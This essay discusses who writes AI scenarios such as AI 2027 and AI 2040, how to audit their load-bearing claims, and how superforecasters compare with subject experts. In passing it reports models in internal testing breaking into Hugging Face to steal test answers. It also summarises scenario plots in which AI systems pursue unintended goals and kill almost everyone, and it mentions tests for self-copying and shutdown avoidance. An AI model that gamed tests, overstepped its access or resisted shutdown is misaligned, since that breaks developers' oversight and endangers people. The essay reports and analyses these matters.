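# Who should write AI scenarios, and what AI forecasters do not know

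## What AI scenarios are and who has written them

An AI scenario is a dated narrative of how artificial intelligence (AI) and its effects might unfold, with a cause for each step. Most start in the present and move forward by months or years, covering what AI systems can do, how companies and governments respond, and how work and daily life change. The best-known example is *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, which the AI Futures Project, a small American nonprofit, published online that April. US Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Few people write scenarios this detailed, and those who do come mostly from AI safety research and forecasting, although their stories also depend on elections, diplomacy and jobs.

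### Scenarios, forecasts and fiction

A forecast gives a probability or number for a stated event or quantity, and anyone can later check it. For example, Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, report that in July 2026 his median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, meaning he saw about an even chance of it happening by then. A scenario about the same development has to describe how it happens, including which company gets there, what its rivals and its government do, and what follows.

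Most AI scenarios then describe takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. (Rodriguez and Cox use the word for the full automation of AI research, which is closer to the start of that period.) In *AI 2027*, takeoff lasts about a year, though its authors thought a pace up to five times slower or faster was also plausible.

A scenario joins many claims, so the whole is far less likely than any one of them. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8^10, or about 11%. In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, a 2025 jasmi.news interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, Kokotajlo called the probability of "literally this scenario" extremely small and described the scenario as one path in a branching tree.

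Lifland explained how the team handled the problem in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The team wrote what it thought most likely on the largest questions, such as how far governments step in and whether AI systems end up with goals their developers did not intend. It then filled in details it knew were improbable. Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AI systems have in the story.

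Choosing the most likely event at every step would not have worked either. Lifland gives the example of a drastic event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. The best guess for each month is that it does not happen, but the chance of at least one such event over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%, so a story without any would be unrealistically calm. He thinks *AI 2027* probably has too few. Getting a detail wrong is therefore a minor flaw in a scenario, much less serious than getting cause and effect wrong.

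Government foresight teams usually write sets of scenarios rather than a single path. The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) combined six critical uncertainties in different ways to produce the five contrasting futures in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). It expects the real future to contain elements of each, and it left out any UK policy response so that officials could test policies against the set. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, a post from the research group Convergence Analysis, recommends this approach as a complement to forecasting, arguing that neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods give reliable predictions about AI. Writing a single dated path is more demanding, because the writers have to take a position on nearly every subject the story touches, including those they know least about.

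The line between scenarios and fiction came up at an online workshop that Kokotajlo and Katja Grace ran in June 2021 for AI Impacts, a small research group that studies the future of AI. In their announcement, *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)* (2021), they asked participants to write plausible future histories, or "vignettes", criticise the implausible parts of each other's work, and revise. One purpose, according to AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), was to check that abstract views about AI have a plausible concrete version.

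Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that participants understood the task in different ways. Some, like him, wrote a timeline that began in the present and dated the events. Many others invented a character and described, say, a day in 2035 when she talks to her AI husband. Such a story may offer insight into 2035, but it skips the fourteen years in between, so critics have no steps to object to.

Kokotajlo distinguishes scenarios from fiction by their purpose. He says most fiction is meant to entertain or to prove a point, whereas he was trying to guess what would happen. Readers cannot inspect an author's purpose, so a more useful test is whether the text gives dates, causes and reasons.

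### From a workshop exercise to *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo expanded his own vignette into *What 2026 looks like* (2021), a long blog post. He wrote a history of 2022, took it as given when writing 2023, and continued this way to 2026. He argued that most authors begin with an ending and arrange the story to reach it, whereas real events run forward. He guesses that the post took him two months of half-time work. He also admitted to making up a good deal, which made it "painfully obvious how little I know about the future".

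Kokotajlo's post held up well. *AI 2027* credits it with anticipating, more than a year before ChatGPT, chatbots that reason step by step, US controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists some misses. The export controls came in late 2022, not mid-2024, and AI mastered the negotiation game Diplomacy three years earlier than predicted. A predicted rise in AI-written propaganda did not happen. This error affected much of the story, since Kokotajlo had the internet splitting by 2026 into four territories, each with its own censorship and propaganda.

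In *AI 2027*, a much larger work, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates coding in early 2027. China steals the company's model, AI systems take over AI research, and superintelligence (AI better than the best humans at every cognitive task) follows within about a year. The story then splits into two branches, or alternative continuations. In one, the company races on and its AI systems eventually kill almost everyone. In the other, it slows down for a few months and keeps control.

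Kokotajlo and Lifland began the work, and others joined in the order listed below. The biographies come from AI Futures Project's *About Us* and the scenario itself, and the information on who did what comes mostly from Lifland's account.

| Person | Joined | Background | Part in *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | At the start | Governance researcher at OpenAI, working on scenario planning | Overall vision and much of the main narrative |
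| Eli Lifland | At the start | Research on AI robustness; first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard when the scenario came out | First draft; forecasts of timelines and takeoff |
| Thomas Larsen | About mid-2024 | Founder of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group; earlier, AI safety research | All parts of the content; much of the late drafting |
| Jonas Vollmer | After Larsen | Co-founder of a talent programme and an AI safety nonprofit | Feedback, exercises and website; not an author |
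| Romeo Dean | After Vollmer, part-time | Computer science student at Harvard; former AI policy fellow | Forecasts of computing power and security |
| Scott Alexander | Towards the end | Blogger | Several rewrites, to make the text engaging |

None of these biographies mentions training in economics or work on Chinese politics.

The AI 2027 team wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then the next, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and did it again. Lifland dates the first version to early 2024, and Kokotajlo dates the draft that became the published text to December of that year. For 2025 and 2026, they relied heavily on extending existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. Those trends were a poorer guide to 2027, when AI in the story begins to speed up its own development, so the team often paused to run tabletop exercises.

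A tabletop exercise is a game in which people play the roles of governments, companies or AI systems in an imagined crisis. Officials use them for practice. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes sessions in which fifteen to twenty senior officials played Cabinet members facing an AI-enabled cyberattack. Kokotajlo's team used them to find ideas. In one game, a player suggested having advanced AI design a reliable lie detector. American and Chinese leaders could then question each other about whether they were keeping to a treaty, which made a treaty easier to reach. The president also began testing his own people for loyalty, and the game went on to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo said his team had not thought of any of this.

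About 25 exercises informed the scenario according to *AI 2027*, or "more than a dozen" according to the AI Futures Project's team page. The version the project offers outside groups takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 people. Past players include AI company researchers, congressional staff and journalists. The game opens in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. Games that start there can show what might follow from that situation, but not whether it will arise.

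The team also sent drafts for comment several times. More than 100 people responded in the largest round, at the end of December 2024. They included dozens of specialists in AI governance, dozens in technical AI work, congressional staff, and people from Washington think tanks. The project thanks several reviewers by name, including the economist Anton Korinek. Commenters can catch errors, but the authors choose which subjects the story covers and which comments to accept.

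Kokotajlo gave two different figures for the work behind *AI 2027* in an interview with jasmi.news. He first said it took five people more than half a year of full-time work, or at least two and a half person-years, and later said it took five full-time people a year, or five person-years. Lifland's account to AXRP suggests a total in between. He described three full-time authors, one of whom joined nine months before publication, with Dean working part-time and Alexander contributing much less time than anyone else.

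Only some of the numerical forecasts that accompany the story shaped it. According to Lifland, the team forecast computing power early and used that forecast directly in the text. The forecasts of timelines and takeoff came later and mainly explained reasoning already in the draft, because moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved past 2027. The team has since added a note that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their medians were later.

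The more hopeful branch also fits poorly with Kokotajlo's rule about writing forwards. Lifland said the authors wrote it second, partly to assume success and see what it would look like. They tried for a while to write a version in which solving the safety problem takes longer than two or three months, but could not come up with politics they found plausible.

### *AI 2040*: a recommendation

The AI Futures Project's next large scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, took about a year and came out in July 2026. It is explicitly "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and verify each other's compliance, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

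Larsen led the work. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists his co-authors as Dean, Lifland, Kokotajlo, Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt. Halstead is a mathematics student who forecasts AI capabilities, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Alexander wrote a smaller share than before and is not a co-author.

AI Futures Project wrote Plan A as a scenario to test the plan itself. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many policy proposals fail once someone tries to write a plausible story in which they make the world better. Plan A makes one large assumption, which is that America makes only good choices. Everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when that benefits them, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains. The authors put the chance of Plan A, or something like it,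 happening at 5–20%.

Events will show how good a prediction *AI 2027* was, but the lack of a deal would not refute *AI 2040*, because its authors think that no deal is the more likely outcome. Critics can assess whether the plan would work, and whether China, Congress and the companies would behave as they do in the story. Kokotajlo has already found one such fault. He told Lawfare in August 2026 that almost nothing important happens in the story before the deal with China, and that serious domestic regulation would more realistically come first.

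### The forecasting communities

Much other public thinking about the future of AI takes place in a few overlapping communities. On prediction platforms such as Metaculus, people post probabilities on dated questions and are scored once the answers are known. Superforecasters are people a forecasting organisation has selected for their record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-term world events. Expert panels put the same questions to many specialists in a field and report the spread of answers. Longer arguments appear on the web forums LessWrong, whose users write about reasoning and AI, and the Effective Altruism Forum, which serves a movement devoted to doing the most good with limited resources. Scenario authors often belong to these communities. The 2021 workshop met in an online space belonging to LessWrong, and Greenblatt came second among 413 entries in a 2025 AI forecasting contest,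 as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. An author who looks for critics there will find people who are good at probabilities and well informed about AI, many of whom have read the same things as the author.

In her 2025 interview, Sun observed that *AI 2027* came with detailed forecasts of computing power, timelines and takeoff but had much less on politics, although a lot of the story depends on it. Later she asked Kokotajlo what kinds of people he would most like to see writing scenarios, especially in areas where his team had felt gaps in its own knowledge.

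## Finding what the authors of a scenario do not know

Earlier in the interview, Sun asked Kokotajlo how his team decided what politicians would do. According to jasmi.news, he said they had asked their reviewers in Washington, but nobody knew, and the team "just picked the best guess and ran with that".

A claim in a scenario is load-bearing when the story would end differently if the claim were false. Guesses about other claims do no harm. *AI 2027* has Vance winning the presidency in 2028, for example, but in the branch where the company races on, humans have probably lost control by the end of 2027, so it hardly matters who wins. Authors have a knowledge gap where a load-bearing claim belongs to a subject they know little about. Anyone planning or judging a scenario can look for these gaps by going through the story claim by claim.

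### The audit

1. List the load-bearing claims. For each event, ask what else in the story would have to change if it did not happen.
2. Name the field whose specialists know most about each claim.
3. Record what supports the claim: a model, data, an expert's comment or a guess.
4. Suppose the claim is false, and sketch the story again from that point to see how far the ending moves.
5. Rank the claims. Put first those that move the ending a lot, have weak support, and fall in a field where specialists know more than the authors.

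Authors can do some of the first step for their readers. In a footnote to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors say they chose one type of military contract only to be concrete. They also write that the story would still make sense if their superintelligent AI were no more persuasive than an ordinary corporate lobbyist, so doubting superhuman persuasion is no reason to reject the ending. But they say the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic" if the AI systems that automate research still reasoned in readable English, because people could spot bad intentions more easily. The assumption that these systems no longer reason in readable English therefore belongs on the list.

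The list can get long. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of scenarios from the Brussels think tank CFG, started with 25 factors and ended with nine. The team gave each a checkable definition. A "clear front-runner", for instance, is a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors. The team dropped factors that follow from others, such as job loss, and factors that work mainly through others, such as a public backlash, which would make a treaty more likely. This avoids counting the same thing twice, but an audit should record the dropped factors, because a team that knows nothing about public opinion will also misjudge the chance of a treaty.

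### The audit applied to *AI 2027*

The scenario's website has five research supplements, listed on AI Futures Project's *Research* page. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander credits them with turning the scenario from a "cool story" into a "research-backed debate contribution". They cover computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security, and none is about politics, diplomacy or the economy.

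The table applies the audit to eight claims. The priorities are an illustration, and the scenario's authors might rank the claims differently.

| Claim in *AI 2027* | Field | Published support | If the claim is false | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 2027, US companies have about seven times China's computing power | Chip industry | Compute supplement | China keeps up without stealing a model | Low |
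| AI automates coding in early 2027 | AI forecasting | Timelines supplement | Similar events come later, perhaps under another president | Low |
| Superintelligence follows within about a year | AI research | Takeoff supplement, using surveys and guesses | Governments have years to react | Medium |
| AI systems end up with goals their developers did not intend | AI safety | Goals supplement, setting out several possibilities | Racing on need not kill anyone | Medium |
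| China steals the leading American model | Computer security | Security supplement | The US lead is longer and the case for racing weaker | Low |
| Congress and the courts do not stop the leading company | US politics and law | One footnote | The race may end before the AI becomes dangerous | High |
| American leaders turn down China's offers of a treaty | Diplomacy, Chinese politics | No supplement; exercises and reviewers' comments | The main reason for racing disappears | High |
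| The committee overseeing the company votes to carry on | Government decision-making | No supplement | The story takes the slowdown branch | Medium |

Estimates in a scenario's supplement can still be weakly supported. In Filan's AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained how the team estimated the length of takeoff. It first guessed how long human researchers alone would need to get from one level of AI to the next, then divided by how much AI would speed them up. As he recalled, one step would take humans about three years, and AI made the work five times faster, so the step would take about seven months. The speed-up came partly from surveys. The three years came from Kokotajlo's ideas and Lifland's rough extrapolations, and Lifland called this the method's biggest weakness. If humans would really need nine years, the step would take almost two years, and the political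 events set in 2027 would stretch into 2029.

The claim about AI goals has even weaker support. When asked how the team decided that the AI would turn against its developers, Lifland said this was probably "the median view of our team going in" and that views are hard to change. The claim gets only medium priority because AI safety is the team's own field and no other profession has a settled answer.

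The political claims are harder to defend, because people outside the team do know more about politics. According to the footnote on Congress and the courts, they do not step in because they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed. A specialist on Congress could test each of these reasons against earlier emergencies. In the story, China's leader offers "unprecedented concessions" for a treaty in November 2027, most Americans favour talks, and the president refuses because America is winning. The team could not find plausible politics for a longer slowdown. That may mean that there is none, or only that nobody on the team knew enough about Beijing or the Senate to find it.

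There is already some evidence about one political claim, the AI Futures Project's view that major government intervention is unlikely before AI can do a research engineer's job. In the scenario, American companies that have fallen behind ask for regulation in July 2027 to slow the leader down. Fortune (2026) reported that real AI companies wanted government-backed guidance a year earlier than that, after OpenAI models under internal testing broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a test. The companies wanted a verifiable slowdown that bound all of them at once, because none could credibly slow down alone. The project's claim may still hold, since a request is not an intervention. But the companies' motive differed from the one in the scenario, and someone who studies how industries seek regulation might have suggested the real one.

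The committee vote affects the ending more than anything else in the table. In the AI Futures Project's scenario the vote is 6–4, so two members changing sides would reverse it. No specialist can predict a vote by ten unnamed people. But the slowdown branch ends with a superintelligence that obeys a small group of company and government officials, and someone who has worked in the White House could say whether a president would share control with a company this way, and whom he would appoint.

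### What an answer is worth

The fifth step depends on the value of information, an idea from decision theory. This means considering, before looking for an answer, how much it could change the conclusion. If every possible answer would leave the conclusion unchanged, finding the answer has no value for this purpose.

Suppose a team puts the chance of a disastrous ending at 70% and has time for one interview. It could ask a China specialist whether Beijing would let foreign inspectors into its data centres. The team thinks there is a 30% chance the answer is yes, which would lower its estimate of disaster to 35%. A no would raise the estimate to 85%. Or it could ask an engineer whether power stations will be ready on time, which it thinks is 50% likely. That answer would change the estimate only to 68% or 72%.

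On average, the China specialist's answer moves the estimate by 0.3 × 35 + 0.7 × 15 = 21 points, and the engineer's moves it by 2. So the team should talk to the China specialist, even if the engineer can be far more precise.

Specialists are seldom certain. If a specialist persuades the team that the chance of inspections is 60%, the chance of disaster becomes 0.6 × 35% + 0.4 × 85% = 55%. If she thinks 30% was about right, the ending stays the same, but the team now has a reason for its number.

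A team that knows nothing about China may have no good grounds for saying 30%. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance, not chance, and that a single probability is not always the best way to express it. A range is more honest here. If the chance of inspections could be anything from 10% to 60%, the chance of disaster ranges from 80% down to 55%, and the width of that second range is a fair measure of the gap in the team's knowledge.

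A correct criticism of a scenario can make little difference to its forecast. In criticising *AI 2027*, the writer Azeem Azhar calculated that American tariffs could raise the cost of an advanced data centre by 15–17%. The *AI 2027* team accepted this but replied that the computing power behind the largest AI grows about fourfold a year, so the delay would probably be a few months at most. At that rate, computing power grows by 17% in about six weeks.

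### Twenty-two people look for the questions that matter

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to measure which questions would change people's minds about AI. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 sceptics. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried group were all experts in relevant fields, recommended by people in the effective altruism movement and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

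The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, online and by video call. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. They looked for questions whose answers would shift their estimates the most, most of them due to be answered by 2030. For each question, they forecast how likely a catastrophe would be if the answer was yes and if it was no.

The institute gives an example of a fairly good question for a worried person who starts with a 25% estimate of the chance of catastrophe. A yes, which has a 20% chance, would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%, so the estimate moves by about 7.5 points on average. For a sceptic starting at 1%, a comparable question moves the estimate by about one point. At least half of each group had a question roughly this informative. The institute rates such a question at 5–10% of the value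 of knowing for certain whether the catastrophe happens.

The best question that mattered to both sides was whether METR, which tests AI systems, or a similar organisation would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer is expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 points to 21.5. The worried group otherwise cared most about research on making AI safe. The sceptics wanted to know about new lethal technologies and AI systems actually seeking power. Near-term economic effects, which people often argue about, hardly mattered to either side.

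The discussions did not bring the groups together either. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates credited something outside the discussions, the attention that policymakers and the public began paying to AI after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. Scientists in other fields who work with their opponents report more change. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that beliefs had shifted, though this was self-reported.

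Much of the disagreement was about the longer run. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments and to the many species that died out after a cleverer one arrived.

The study, published in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), is small, and its organisers chose people because they disagreed. The 5% also rests on participants' predictions of how they would react, and the institute knew of no earlier AI study to compare it with. The study still offers two practical lessons for an audit. People who disagree should rank the claims separately, because a worried team will put the questions that worry it first. The ranking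 also depends on which conclusion is at stake. Economic questions did little to change estimates of extinction risk, but they would matter a great deal in a scenario about jobs and wages.

New experts can't resolve every disagreement. If two contributors differ because one thinks the world changes slowly, interviews probably won't settle it, and the authors have to take a side or write a second branch.

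### Assumptions the authors do not notice

An audit starts from a list of claims, and authors cannot list those they have not noticed making. The table above omits the assumption that one American company stays clearly ahead of the others, although the story depends on it. Max Harms, an early critic of the scenario, raised it within weeks of publication.

Lifland told Filan that the assumption came from early 2024, when OpenAI seemed to be ahead and the team's default was to expect that to continue. The race looked closer as publication approached, but changing the assumption by then would have affected the whole story. He said that if several companies were level, the public would probably see new AI sooner and the companies might race harder, but one group would be less likely to end up with all the power. He now thinks the team could have foreseen the close race if it had guessed that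 computing power would be spread across several companies.

Another missing row concerns money. In *AI 2027*, the company keeps its best AI secret for months while its spending rises sharply. The policy writer Anton Leicht objected that investors and governments would not keep supporting such spending unless they saw successful products. The *AI 2027* team answered that private demonstrations would be enough for a year, and pointed to Safe Superintelligence, which was valued at $30 billion without having made a product. That one valuation is weak evidence that investors would keep funding a company whose data centres cost $200 billion in the story. Someone who finances data centres could say much more about what investors would accept.

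Hidden assumptions also appear in the best-researched parts. Peter Johnson, a reader, found that one of the timelines models assumed progress would accelerate so strongly that the starting point barely mattered, and even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach human-level AI within a few years. The team replied that it relied more on a second model, but agreed that it should have made the effect of this assumption clearer.

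Someone outside the team also has to read the story, preferably before seeing the authors' own list. At each step, the reader should write down what would have to be true for the next event to follow. Several readers from different fields will find more of these conditions than one reader would, since an economist and a diplomat will question different steps. CFG asked its outside experts to challenge its scenarios and to name plausible ones it had missed. The AI Futures Project offered $100 for an error and at least $250 for an argument that would have led it to write a substantially different story, but only after publishing the story. It is better to send these readers an outline than a finished draft, because the authors can still move or remove the leading company in an afternoon.

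## Choosing between subject experts and skilled forecasters

One of the most doubtful claims in *AI 2027* is that Congress and the courts do not stop the leading company. A team checking this claim could ask a political scientist who has spent a career studying Congress, or a superforecaster who knows less about Congress but has a long record of assigning accurate probabilities to elections, wars and votes. People who work on AI disagree sharply about which of the two to trust more.

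### The argument

Superforecasting grew out of doubts about experts. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed about how the cold war was going and what would come next. Tetlock then collected political experts' predictions for about two decades and found them less accurate than crude statistical extrapolation. Experts who explained everything by one big theory did worse than those who borrowed ideas from many places. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, mentions the result as a reason to doubt its own respondents. It also gives a reason for hope, since progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been regular over long periods, even though nobody can predict single breakthroughs.

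Tetlock and his collaborators later ran forecasting tournaments funded by an American intelligence agency. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "superforecaster" for people who were in the most accurate 2% in one of those years, or who did very well on a public forecasting site afterwards. Their accuracy lasted over several years, so luck does not explain it. Tournaments usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Confident mistakes therefore worsen a score heavily, which discourages attachment to a favourite theory.

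Defenders of superforecasters also argue that some AI questions span several fields, and that nobody has a record of accurate forecasts in all of them. For example, the share of American medical care that AI will provide in 2032 depends on what AI can do, what regulators allow and how quickly hospitals change their habits. The defenders say that an "expert" on such a question is often just someone with strong views on a complicated subject. They would start from the superforecasters' number and move towards the specialists' number as far as the specialists' record justifies, though they admit that nobody has worked out how far that is.

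Subject experts know how their subject works, which is why a strong chess player is a better source of chess moves than a superforecaster. Critics in AI safety think AI may be closer to chess than to world politics, so they give little weight to a forecaster's good record on elections. They also think superforecasters may be using the wrong base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before. People who know little about a subject fall back on base rates, and new technologies have never wiped out humanity, but that is the wrong comparison if advanced AI is more like a new and cleverer species. Some people who have talked to many forecasters say that the forecasters often didn't know the arguments for expecting AI to transform the world and weren't interested in them.

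Defenders of superforecasters find this criticism partly circular, because the critics judge superforecasters by whether they accept arguments the critics already believe. Specialists who read the same forums can also share the same mistakes.

Subject expertise and forecasting skill are both useful, and which matters more depends on the claim. Whether AI can automate coding in 2027 is a technical question, and someone who builds AI systems can examine its parts. Whether an American president would turn down a treaty is much closer to the questions superforecasters have practised on, although none of that practice took place in a world with superhuman coders. A few people, such as Lifland, are both subject experts and skilled forecasters, but nobody on the *AI 2027* team combined forecasting skill with a background in Congress or China.

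### A tournament with both groups

The best direct comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the other half were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions online with others of their own type and forecast again. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another round of debate and forecasts. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

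By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports almost identical accuracy for superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

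Overall parity hides a difference on AI. The table gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, an exam covering dozens of academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
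| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts, but both overestimated progress in climate technology. A kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, whereas superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their better results on AI may therefore come partly from a general tendency to expect fast progress, as well as from knowledge.

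The parity result is also weaker evidence about scenarios than it seems. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which those methods predict well. A takeoff scenario describes a period when trends break, and such questions give forecasters little chance to show they understand why trends might break. The experts may also have been unusual, since 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters.

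Taking the median of people's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. A team that can pay for five short consultations should probably ask five people the same important question before it worries about which group they belong to.

The institute found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy on the 38 questions and views on long-term AI risk. A sceptic who expects AI to stay under control and a pessimist who expects disaster can be equally good at predicting next year's test scores, so a team cannot rely on its most accurate forecaster to decide how its scenario should end.

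### A panel that answers questions about AI every month

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, began in June 2025 and asks five or six questions in each monthly survey. Murphy and colleagues counted 339 experts in the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The organisers looked for experts that policymakers would be likely to consult, and many are prominent. For example, 30 of the 41 computer science professors work at top-20 institutions.

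Among the experts who responded to the survey, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited, and 8% worked at leading AI companies, compared with 18%. The organisers gave more weight to underrepresented groups to correct for this, and the main results barely changed. But weighting cannot make up for people who were never on the original list, and about 60% of the experts on it lived in North America. A scenario team that needs to know how people in Jakarta or Lagos would react to AI will therefore get little help from the panel's averages.

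The four professions expected much the same future. The institute compared them in pairs on each suitable question, and 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. These results give little support to the common view that economists are sceptical and AI company staff excitable. Individuals still disagreed a great deal. About half of the total variation in the forecasts came from differences between people, and the other half from each person's own uncertainty. A team that hires an economist to get a more cautious forecast may therefore not get one. It would do better to ask candidates what they expect and why, and to hire economists for their knowledge of wages and investment.

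Experts and superforecasters were also close on most questions, but not on self-driving cars. The median expert expected them to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, and the median superforecaster 8%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helped to write the panel's first paper, explained why he forecast a share of 2.2% for 2027, against the experts' 7.3%. He started from the growth of the taxi company Waymo, whose trips were roughly doubling each year, then considered factories, capital and regulators city by city. He compared AI's abilities to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly. This reasoning is useful to scenario writers, who often have a technology spread as soon as it works.

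Some of the panel's figures are easy to misread. Experts in the survey estimated what share of the panel would choose the "rapid" scenario as the closest match to reality in 2030. The institute first reported their average answer, 23%, as the chance they gave to rapid AI progress by 2030, then corrected the wording after readers objected.

In April and May 2026, the panel again rated how much AI will matter by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Most people changed their forecasts only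 a little, and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point.

On some questions, the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80% success rate, in 2028, and the median expert said 2030. For AI that beats nearly all professionals at nearly all non-physical work, the median superforecaster said 2047 and the median expert 2050, assuming it comes this century. The superforecasters had moved their forecasts about twice as far as the experts on the Richter question, which fits their reputation for updating on new evidence. But an author who consulted them in 2025 would have received their old forecasts, and even the new ones may be too slow. Both groups expected the best AI to handle tasks of about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, and an Anthropic model reached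 three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

### The Millennium Prize forecasts

Events have already tested the panel's forecasts on one question from 2025. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000, and only one had been solved by 2025. In August and September of that year, the panel estimated how likely AI was to solve one, or substantially help solve one, by each of three dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the experts' medians, and the superforecasters as a group gave similar answers.

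| Date | Median expert | Mayland | Could a proof from late 2026 count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 2% | No |
| 2030 | 20% | 40% | Yes, if Clay accepts it in time |
| 2040 | 60% | 80% | Yes |

The first solution came about a year later, in September 2026, when OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

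The 2027 answer is "no" because the survey counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, and Clay waits at least two years after publication. Mayland found this rule and put his 2027 forecast near zero, which was excellent forecasting and will help his score. But a scenario author who took the panel's 10% as the chance that AI would be good enough at mathematics by 2027 would have been badly misled. Before using a number from a survey, a team has to read the question's rules and check whether it measures what the story needs.

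The 2030 forecasts are a fairer test of what people expected from the technology, although the two-year rule lowered those too. A single surprise would prove little, because an event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. But this one follows four in the 2022 tournament, and all five were in the same direction. After the Navier-Stokes result, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. The Riemann proof soon became a sixth surprise, arriving more than a month before that deadline.

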